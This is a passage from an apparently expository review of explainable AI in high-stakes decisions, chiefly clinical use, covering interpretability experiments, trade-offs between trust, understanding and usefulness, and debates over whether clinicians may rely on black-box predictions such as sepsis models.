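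The argument for concrete tasks is that researchers can easily think they understand something when they don't. A neat diagram of a circuit may leave out most of what matters, and a task with a measurable result will expose that. But a tool that does well on today's tasks may still fail on a danger that nobody thought to include. Someone who fully understood how a model worked could predict its behaviour in new situations, which is what an auditor most wants and what no finite set of tasks can guarantee. Partial understanding doesn't guarantee it either, and nobody has yet understood a large model more than partially.

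The two sides also disagree less about methods than about how to judge them. Suppressing the preeclampsia features and seeing the model ask a different question is both a concrete test with a clear result and a small piece of reverse engineering. A hospital that wants to know whether a particular model relies on a particular wrong cue would need only a test of this kind, not a complete account of the network.

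### If the explanation is faithful, why keep the black box?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black box models in high-stakes decisions and use models they can understand directly. If a simple explanation matches a black box in every case, a hospital can use the explanation as its model and discard the black box. An explanation that matches in only 95 cases out of 100 is wrong about the other five, and the doctor doesn't know which five. Rudin also showed that an explanation can be too incomplete to explain anything. One heat map method highlighted almost the same pixels in a picture of a dog to explain why it might be a husky and why it might be a flute.

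Afroogh and colleagues turn the argument into a paradox. They argue that if a second model explains the first completely, the first is no longer a black box and needs no explanation. If the second model is incomplete, people need a third to explain how the first two are related, then perhaps a fourth, and so on without end.

Neither half of the paradox is convincing as it stands. The regress stops as soon as someone measures how often the explanation is wrong. A nurse can rely on a thermometer that is accurate to within 0.2 degrees without knowing what causes its remaining errors. A complete explanation also doesn't necessarily make a model understandable. A printout of every weight in the mortality network of Avati and colleagues would be complete and faithful, but nobody could follow it. If an explanation did make the network understandable, the explanation would have succeeded, and there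 would be no contradiction.

Rudin's version is stronger because it concerns simple explanations, but it applies mainly to explanations of a whole model. An explanation of one prediction can be simple and accurate and still be unable to replace the black box. For example, it is correct that a higher temperature would raise the risk for the patient at 39°C, but the hospital still needs the model for the patient at 35°C.

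Some philosophers argue that an explanation can give understanding without closely matching the model. Will Fleisher (2022) compares explanations of AI models to the idealisations that scientists use. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it helps people understand why a sealed container may burst when it gets hot. The law leaves out details that make little difference to the pressure. Andrés Páez (2019) likewise argues that the aim should be understanding, which people can get from simplified models that are not literally true. Barez and colleagues accept this for written rationales, so they ask for the critical causes, not every calculation.

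This reply works only if the simplification leaves out nothing the reader needs. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, two explanations predicted the model's output well but left out race and gender. That may be an acceptable idealisation for someone who only wants to predict the output, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model uses race. Physicists also know roughly when the gas law breaks down, for example at very high pressure, while a doctor looking at a feature attribution usually has no such guide to when it fails.

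Rudin's practical advice can be right even if the logical argument is not decisive. If a model that people can understand performs as well as a black box, the hospital loses nothing by choosing it. Grote defends this advice with conditions. Very simple models may not be feasible for tasks such as reading medical images, but developers can build understandable parts into a neural network. Grote's example is a mammogram system by Barnett and colleagues (2021) that incorporates the way radiologists reason from earlier cases. The comparison with earlier cases is part of how such a system reaches its prediction, so nobody has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards.

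## How do the three goals conflict in one explanation interface?

### Understanding against usefulness

Rudin's advice to replace black boxes with understandable models works best if people who understand a model also use it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model, and some could see the model's formula.

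The simpler of two models used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The other model added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. For each model, some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. Another group had no model. After rounding to the nearest $100,000, the two models gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so the groups differed only in what they could see of the model.

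In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments with their real prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, while those who saw all eight weights were the worst, even though they had the most information about their model.

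Being able to predict the model did not lead to better estimates. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates. But people with the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. They reported slightly more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

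The last two apartments had features that made the model fail. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model valued it at 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model valued it at $1,190,000. People without a model came closest to the sale price, and people who saw a model's weights were further from it than people who saw only predictions.

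| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Effect of visible weights on correcting large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Cut all prices to a tenth | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | Had people estimate every price before they saw the model | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | Warned some people about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, no significant effect with it |

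Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights overloaded people with information and made them overlook the unusual number of bathrooms. The fourth experiment supports this, because the disadvantage disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers also considered whether people had stuck too closely to their own guesses of the model's output, which stayed on the screen in the first two experiments. That can't be the whole reason, because the fourth experiment did not ask for such guesses, and people who saw the weights without the message still did worse.

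People may also have started using the formula to judge prices themselves. In a pilot study, people who had seen the two-feature formula gave estimates unusually close to the model's predictions, even before they saw those predictions. Someone who has learned that a bathroom is worth $350,000 will overvalue a third bathroom just as the model does.

The visible weights were very useful to the researchers, who had time to look for faults. They noticed the large weight on bathrooms and invented apartments on which it would cause errors, which would have been much harder with a black box. But the same weights hindered the participants, who had to price one apartment after another. These participants were laypeople using a linear model, so experts with other models may behave differently.

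### Trust against usefulness

An interface that makes people think before they follow a prediction can protect them from wrong ones, but they may not enjoy using it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) borrows this idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick judgement. The paper calls such devices cognitive forcing functions.

In their experiment, 199 crowd workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. It also suggested replacements and explained how much each one would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. Some people saw this advice at once, and one version also showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was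 unsure. Others saw the advice only after clicking a button, committing to an answer, or waiting 30 seconds.

| Result | No AI | Advice at once | Click, commit or wait first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
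| Wish to use the system often, from 1 to 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once, and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. Rejecting more of the right advice offset most of what people gained by rejecting wrong advice. The forcing designs could still be worthwhile where following a wrong prediction does much more harm than ignoring a right one.

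The abstract describes a general trade-off, in which people gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the differences in trust and liking across all participants were not statistically significant. They were significant among people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In this group, trust fell from 3.89 with immediate advice to 3.56 with the forcing designs, and the wish to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Neither rating fell among the other participants. The people high in need for cognition also benefited most from the forcing designs when the AI was wrong.

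If people can dislike a design that helps them, a designer who relies on their ratings may choose the wrong one. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) had already shown this with another question about food, whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients. Each person saw two kinds of explanation for a simulated AI's answers. One showed four similar plates of food, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

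The researchers compared two ways of testing the explanations. In a proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, people made the decision themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw explanations.

| Result | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: predicted the AI's decision correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
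| Real task: preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preference reversed between the tasks. In the real task, people also trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, although they caught fewer of its mistakes. Accuracy on the proxy task was the same for both explanations, so it would not have helped a designer choose between them either. The proxy task measures simulatability, which is a reasonable test of understanding but did not predict usefulness.

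A likely reason is that people can't do the proxy task without studying the explanation, while in the real task they can ignore it and follow the advice. When the researchers asked 11 other people to do the real task and think aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention, so even thinking aloud, a standard way of observing users, can change which design seems best.

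### Trust against understanding

Designers of recommender systems, which suggest things such as books and films, have long distinguished between the purposes of an explanation. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) lists seven: effectiveness, satisfaction, transparency, scrutability, trust, persuasiveness and efficiency. In a later lecture, Tintarev defines transparency as explaining how the system works, which corresponds to understanding, and effectiveness as helping users make good decisions, which corresponds to usefulness. Persuasiveness means convincing users to try or buy something, and scrutability means letting them tell the system that it is wrong.

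An explanation can persuade without being effective. In 2005, Bilgic and Mooney asked people to rate a recommended book from its explanation alone, and again after reading about the book. If the explanation was effective, the two ratings should agree. A chart of similar readers' ratings made people expect to like the book more than they did after reading about it. Keywords from the book's description gave them more accurate expectations. In music recommendations, explanations that mentioned friends' tastes changed how much people expected to like an artist, but not their opinion when they listened a week later.

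A bookshop may be content with an explanation that persuades customers to buy the recommended book, at least until they notice that they often dislike what it recommends. Customers need explanations that also make some books look unappealing. Neither the shop nor its customers have much use for the full calculation behind a recommendation, which might compare thousands of customers.

A fuller explanation of a model can reduce trust by revealing something people dislike. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, most law students rejected the model when they saw its real rules and accepted it when they saw an explanation that left out race and gender. The second explanation was misleading, but a designer who aimed only for trust would have chosen it.

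Language models create a similar conflict between a tidy argument and a long reasoning trace. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues on exam problems, people found traces less helpful than arguments written afterwards. But they judged answers more accurately when they found a trace unhelpful (66.7% correct) than when they found it helpful (55.8%). The published figures imply that they accepted about 84% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and only about 22% when they did not.

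Answers with unhelpful traces were wrong somewhat more often than the others, about 56% of the time compared with 45%. A confusing trace may therefore have been a sign of an error that a polished argument would have hidden.

People can also mistake an argument for an answer as a description of how the model produced it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Many, especially those who knew little about language models, took its supporting details as an account of how it had found the answer. One regarded a citation as an explanation because it implied that the information had come from that source. Three who knew a lot about language models rejected this idea, and one of them said the model had learned to write text that looks like an explanation.

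### Showing a chatbot's reasons, sources and confidence

Kim and colleagues then tested how sources and explanations that give supporting details affect people's decisions. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, and others with an explanation, links to sources or both. The table shows the share of people whose final answer agreed with Theta's. The last two columns show people's accuracy calculated from these shares, first for the experiment and then for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would treat its answers the same way.

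| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy, chatbot 50% right | Accuracy, chatbot 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which explanations usually don't do. People accepted many wrong answers even without explanations or sources because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

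The best display depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Sources alone gave the highest accuracy in the experiment, but by calculation, sources with an explanation should do better once the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. However, people would accept more of the remaining errors. The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that people may check a reliable chatbot less often.

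Explanations also raised people's satisfaction about as much when Theta was wrong as when it was right. When Theta gave no sources, adding an explanation raised the average rating of its justification from 2.58 to 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. The share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71.4% to 28.2% for right answers, and almost as much for wrong ones. A designer who measured only satisfaction would have judged the explanations highly successful in both cases.

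Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. When the explanation contradicted itself, 69.7% of people agreed with the wrong answer, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. This comparison rests on only three contradictory explanations, which the researchers had not planned, but it suggests that making an explanation smoother could remove evidence that readers need.

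A source helps mainly if people read it, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the difference does not measure the effect of reading. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that chatbots sometimes cite invented or irrelevant ones, which could raise trust without giving people anything to check.

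Displayed reasoning has a similar weakness when people don't examine it closely. In an experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning, some with deliberate errors. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who missed an error often still reported high trust. If readers judge the reasoning by whether they agree with the answer, they can't use it to check the answer.

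Showing the model's confidence has not solved the problem either. In the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who saw the probability of each answer accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference.

### One panel on a triage screen

Suppose a nurse in an emergency department uses the invented risk score from the earlier example, which combines age, breathing rate and blood lactate, to decide which patients a doctor should see first. An alert appears when the score is above 6. The 80-year-old patient in that example scores 7.15, so the nurse sees one. But someone mishandled the blood sample, and the patient's true lactate is 1.5, not the recorded 5.5. With the true value, the score would be 5.15 and no alert would appear. The screen has room for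 one short panel beside the alert.

| Goal | Text of the panel |
|---|---|
| Trust | This patient's readings closely match those of patients who needed urgent care. |
| Usefulness | Lactate has risen from 1.5 to 5.5 in an hour. At the earlier value there would be no alert. |
| Understanding | Age adds 1.6, breathing 2.8 and lactate 2.75. Total 7.15, alert above 6. |

The panel designed for trust makes the nurse more likely to call the doctor, who then sees this patient before someone who is sicker. A less misleading version could state that nine of the last ten alerts were right. That would help the nurse judge how far to trust the alerts in general, but the same sentence would appear beside every alert, so it couldn't show that this one is wrong.

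The panel designed for usefulness gives the nurse something to check. A rise that large in an hour is suspicious if the patient looks no worse, and a second blood test can show whether the first reading was right. But if it was right, waiting for the second test delays urgent treatment. If the screen also imposed a 30-second wait before each alert, as in one of the forcing designs, 40 alerts in a shift would take up 20 minutes.

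This panel also teaches the nurse little about the score. Suppose another patient is having a stroke but has the same age, breathing rate and lactate as the average patient in the earlier example. The score is 3.75, so there is no alert and no panel. A nurse who knows that the score uses only these three inputs can foresee that it will miss such patients, but one who has only read explanations of alerts may take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

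The panel designed for understanding contains nearly everything the nurse needs to discover the problem with the blood sample. But the nurse has to suspect the lactate value, work out that a normal reading would lower the score by 2, and compare the result with 6 while other patients wait. As in the apartment experiments, the numbers may also distract the nurse from the odd reading. For a real model with hundreds of inputs, a complete panel would not fit on the screen, and a shortened one would no longer show exactly how the model reached its output.

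For a nurse who has to act on the alert, the useful panel seems the best choice. The hospital can explain in training what the score ignores, and it can examine the record of past alerts when it decides whether to install the system. The screen doesn't need to show either one while the nurse is deciding what to do.

### Proposed remedies and their evidence

Giving different people different views is the most obvious way to avoid the conflict. Afroogh and colleagues complain that researchers pursue incompatible goals under the name of explainable AI, and they propose systems tailored to particular groups of users. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, give a more detailed reason for doing so. They collected the criteria by which researchers judge explanations and found that some of them compete:

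- A complete explanation covers everything the model uses, while a compact one gives only what is necessary.
- A stable explanation stays the same for similar cases, but a faithful one has to change if the model treats those cases differently.

The right balance depends on the task. Liao and colleagues suggest that an engineer looking for faults needs a faithful explanation, while a layperson making a decision may accept a less faithful one if it is compact. They cite research in which people who had to decide quickly were less interested in how a model works overall. They also surveyed experts and crowd workers on which criteria matter in which contexts. Such surveys can identify what people want, but the reversed preferences in the fat experiment are a reason not to assume that what they want will help them.

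Some experimental evidence supports separate views. The visible weights in the apartment experiments helped the researchers find faults but hindered people estimating prices. Palod and colleagues also found that the best display varied with people's knowledge of a problem. People who thought they could solve it given time were most accurate when they saw arguments on both sides (64.0%, compared with 47.4% for the answer alone). Those who said they already knew the solution were most accurate with the answer alone (80.0%). These subgroups were small, and neither study compared a tailored interface with a common one.

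Dividing the views by job title may work poorly. Liao and colleagues point out that people in any role may want to check a model for bias or find out how to improve it. The nurse who needs a compact panel during a shift may need the full calculation the next day to report a fault. A link between the two views would help this nurse more than a user account that permits only one.

A designer could also hide an explanation until someone asks for it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this for a model's weights but did not test it. The closest evidence comes from the forcing designs for the meal task, one of which made people click to see both the AI's suggestion and its explanation. Together, the forcing designs reduced overreliance, and the researchers found no significant differences between them. But the result doesn't show what would happen if people saw the prediction and had to ask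 only for the explanation. The unopened sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues suggest that many people would never ask.

People might use an interactive explanation more if it could answer their own questions. Afroogh and colleagues describe a review by Hoffman of 34 explainable systems, chosen from 165 articles. The review concluded that interactive systems helped people most in making sense of an AI, and that they were the rarest kind. However, making sense of a system is closer to understanding than to usefulness, and a nurse with a queue of patients may not have time for a conversation with it.

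The evidence is better for warning people about unusual cases, because the fourth apartment experiment randomly assigned who saw a warning. The warning improved their estimates whether or not they could see the model's weights. But the researchers knew in advance which apartments were unusual. A hospital would need a second program to detect unusual patients, and staff might learn to ignore its warnings if they were often false.

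The remaining proposal, from Tintarev and Masthoff, is to state the purpose of an explanation and test it for that purpose. The two tasks in the fat experiment are the best argument for this, since a designer who used the proxy task would not have learned which explanation helped people catch errors. The choice of test cases also matters. If Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had tested only ordinary apartments, they would have concluded that showing the two-feature formula helped people understand the model and did no harm.

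For the triage screen, a test of usefulness would compare nurses' decisions with and without the panel, and would include alerts caused by faulty readings. In a test of understanding, nurses would predict the score for new patients, including the patient with a stroke. A test of trust would check whether their confidence falls when the alerts become less accurate. If the panel is meant to convey uncertainty, Liao and colleagues suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain, because the usual simulatability test doesn't measure this.

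## Should clinicians use predictions whose basis they do not know?

A nurse can act sensibly on an alert without seeing the calculation behind it. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London went further and argued that clinicians may use predictions that nobody can explain, because medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing how. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.
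2. Theories of how treatments work are often incomplete or wrong, so careful tests of a treatment's results are better evidence than a plausible explanation.
3. A black box resembles such a treatment. People may not know how it reaches its predictions, but they can measure how often the predictions are right.
4. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it will miss more diagnoses or order more unnecessary tests, and the understanding may not make up for this.
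5. Clinicians may therefore use a black box for a task if tests have shown that it performs that task better than the alternatives.

London supports the second premise with treatments that doctors adopted because of a convincing theory. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. Researchers also stopped a trial of high-dose vitamin supplements in people at high risk of lung cancer early, because those who took the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate. Bridge builders can rely on theory because they know the relevant forces well, but such knowledge is rare in medicine.

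Clinicians' own judgement can also be a black box. Patients often differ from the people in a drug's trials, and a doctor who adjusts a treatment for such a patient may be unable to say what guided the decision.

London defends the fourth premise by calling a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients can expect to benefit from it. Understanding a model may bring them little benefit, because models learn associations rather than causes. One model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of readmission to hospital. A doctor who knows this still doesn't know what the negative test indicates or how to prevent the readmission.

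London attaches conditions to this conclusion. Developers should state which tasks a model is fit for, much as a drug's label lists its approved uses, and find out where the model becomes inaccurate. Trials should compare the model with standard care and measure results that matter to patients, and hospitals should keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

Nigam Shah made the same comparison in the Stanford HAI article. He said that doctors routinely prescribe 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work, because randomised trials have convinced them that the drugs help. He also compared models to weather forecasts, saying that someone who learns a day ahead that it will rain doesn't need to know how the forecaster worked it out.

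The weather comparison suits predictions that soon prove right or wrong, because anyone can check how often they were right. It suits a ten-year risk of heart attack less well, since doctors would have to wait ten years to do the same check. Shah also limits his argument to models that advise people. When a model automatically denies someone bail, a loan or housing, he thinks the law should require a causal explanation.

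### Reliability as a reason for belief

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base a similar argument on reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing something if a reliable process produced the belief. They imagine a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff are justified in believing that a particular dose is right because the program gets doses right most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that a program is reliable:

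- its results agree with known solutions and experimental data
- its results reflect the thing it models and not some accident of how developers built it
- similar programs have a record of success or failure
- experts in the field have assessed it.

Grote objects that Durán and Jongsma's account is too vague to apply. They define a reliable system as one that is more likely to give a trustworthy result next time than an unreliable system that has been right by luck. Grote points out that a model only slightly better than a poor predecessor would then count as reliable. A hospital needs to know how accurate a model must be, but the definition sets no minimum. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They say that their approach doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

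Doctors can have good reason to trust a prediction and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first, but they weigh the harms differently.

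If London's argument is sound, clinicians can have warranted trust in a model and make better decisions with it while knowing nothing about its internals. Shen reached the same conclusion about trust in general. On London's argument, clinicians can do without knowledge of the internals when they have good enough tests, though that knowledge may still be useful.

### How far a model resembles a drug

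The comparison with drugs is weakest where those tests are missing. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues reported that most medical AI devices sold in the United States had reached the market by a route that usually requires no clinical trial. The maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

Randomised trials of medical AI are no longer rare. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, included 54 of them, published between 2017 and 2025. They covered 54 different systems, an average of one trial per system, and the smallest had a sample of 20. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, which updated its search in April 2026, included 31 trials with about 1.7 million patients, but it still describes the evidence on effectiveness in practice as inconsistent.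 Neither review includes every trial, and some trials may appear in both.

This gap is a stronger objection to current practice than to London, who asks for such trials. A model tested only on past records is like a drug that has not yet been given to patients, so the comparison with drugs gives doctors no reason to use it.

Grote objects that even good trials of a model may not show that it will work elsewhere. Doctors can often expect a drug that worked in a trial to work elsewhere if the trial included patients like theirs, but a model may fail at another hospital in the same city because the staff use different cameras or label their data differently. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists in development, but at a hospital in Thailand poor lighting produced many images it couldn't grade.

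The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much results can vary between sites. It is part of a widely used electronic patient record system and warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Early warnings matter because each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

Researchers usually report the accuracy of such a model as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations of the first version. The model was slightly worse than guessing in one evaluation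 and fairly good in another.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Even so, most of its alerts may be false, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 40 of them and 95 of the other 950. It correctly classifies 80% of the patients with sepsis and 90% of the rest, but only 40 of its 135 alerts, about 30%, are correct. In the study, few alerts were correct and staff received a great many of them. The paper recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

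A simpler model would not necessarily have performed better at other hospitals. The first version was a regression with fixed weights, which people can read fairly easily. The second is a large collection of decision trees, which is much harder to read, but each hospital trains it on its own data. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies, but it suggests that local training can matter more than simplicity.

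A tablet contains the same dose in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on how local staff take measurements, order tests and write notes. Evidence about a model therefore goes out of date sooner and applies to fewer places than evidence about a drug. This is a reason to test models more often, but it doesn't show that clinicians need to understand how the models work internally.

Besides knowing that a drug works on average, clinicians also know its indications, its side effects and which patients it is unsuitable for. One critic of the lithium comparison argues that doctors who prescribe lithium know the factors in their own decision, and can decide against it if, for example, the trials included hardly anyone of the patient's age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reply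 that a doctor can do the same with a black-box model by comparing the patient with the people in its training data.

The reply holds if developers publish that information. The comparison with drugs supports letting clinicians use a model without knowing how it works, but only if they know when it works, for whom, and how it tends to fail.

### Faults that tests on past data miss

The best reason to look inside a model is that it can pass its tests and still be dangerous. Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a neural network for pneumonia was more accurate than the alternatives, but it predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma because such patients had received extra treatment, usually in intensive care.

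Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, but only 5% of those with asthma do, because they receive intensive care, without which 20% would die. A model that gives asthmatic patients a 5% risk is right about past patients, and it will pass any test on records from hospitals that treat asthma the same way. But if a hospital uses the score to decide whom to send home, the asthmatic patients it sends home will have a 20% risk of death.

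London replies that the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, so a hospital could use it to find patients for whom that care is not enough. Using it to decide who needs care in the first place would be a mistake, because nobody had tested it for that task. London adds that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

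That last claim holds only if the records include enough asthmatic patients who did not go to intensive care. If the hospital sent nearly all of them there, its data can't be used to tell how they would have fared without it, and the few it didn't send were probably the mildest cases. A trial in which doctors used the score to decide on admission could have revealed the fault, but perhaps only after patients had died.

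Caruana and colleagues instead preferred more transparent models, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. They could do this because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If nobody had known the effect of the misleading input, a doctor reading the model would have had no reason to object to it.

Testing can more easily detect when models rely on hospital markers. Grote describes a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The models were highly accurate, but many relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such details can predict the diagnosis if, for example, most of the Covid images come from one hospital and most of the others from elsewhere. The model's accuracy would fall at a hospital with different markers.

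The table compares ways of finding these two faults and the uneven performance of the first sepsis model.

| Fault | More records from the same hospitals | Records from other hospitals | Trial in which doctors act on the prediction | Looking inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk score for asthma | Would miss it | Would find it only if they treat asthma differently | Could find it, but patients might die first | Would find it if a doctor reviewed the model |
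| Reliance on X-ray markers | Would miss it | Would find it if their markers differ | Would find it at a hospital with different markers | Would find it if the marker is easy to recognise |
| Weak sepsis warnings at some sites | Would miss it | Would find it | Would find it | Would probably miss it |

A test at another hospital would show that an X-ray model had failed, but not why. A heat map centred on the printed text could show the reason. Grote accepts that heat maps can expose obvious cases like this, but thinks they reveal little about how a model works as a whole. He also doubts that developers can solve the problem with data alone, because medical datasets are often small and contain too many misleading details to remove.

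Looking inside a model is a useful addition to testing, but developers and reviewing doctors should do it before the hospital installs the model. Showing an explanation beside each prediction would leave that work to a clinician who has little time and only one patient's result to judge from.

### Explanations, simpler models or neither

Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't require explanations of medical black boxes. A post-hoc explanation may not give the model's actual reasons, so it can make doctors think they understand the model when they don't. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding". Explanations that change sharply when a few pixels change would also give doctors good reason to doubt the system.

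They also doubt that explanations help investigators find out who or what caused a mistake. A medical system may contain several black boxes, and an investigator would have to piece together an approximate explanation of each. They would prefer regulators to ask for well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output responds.

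Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam took a similar position in the same year in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that current explanation methods can't reliably support decisions about individual patients, and that thorough testing, including at other sites, is a more direct way to make models safe.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can improve people's working understanding of a black box, increase the combined accuracy of clinicians and models, and help clinicians justify their decisions. This is compatible with much of what Babic and colleagues say, because an explanation can be wrong about a model's computation and still help a doctor notice a bad prediction. Experiments are needed to show whether explanations do this in practice, and the pooled benefit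 in Haag's review was close to zero.

A different response is to use models that people can understand from the start. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, agree that post-hoc explanations have serious limits, but they reject London's preference for accuracy. A prediction helps a patient only if a clinician interprets it well and acts on it, so the more accurate model may not do more good.

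Suppose 1,000 patients have a treatable disease. A black box identifies 900 of them and a simpler model identifies 850. If doctors follow 80% of the black box's correct alerts and 90% of the simpler model's, 720 patients receive treatment with the black box and 765 with the simpler model. The simpler model gets more patients treated whenever doctors follow its correct alerts at least 6% more often than the black box's. This calculation leaves out false alerts, which doctors might also follow more often with the simpler model.

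Hatherley and colleagues support this argument with research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. People do this most often when they are experts in the subject, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque. Hatherley and colleagues also cite interviews in which some pathologists said a model that marked suspicious areas didn't have to be very accurate, because they would examine those areas themselves.

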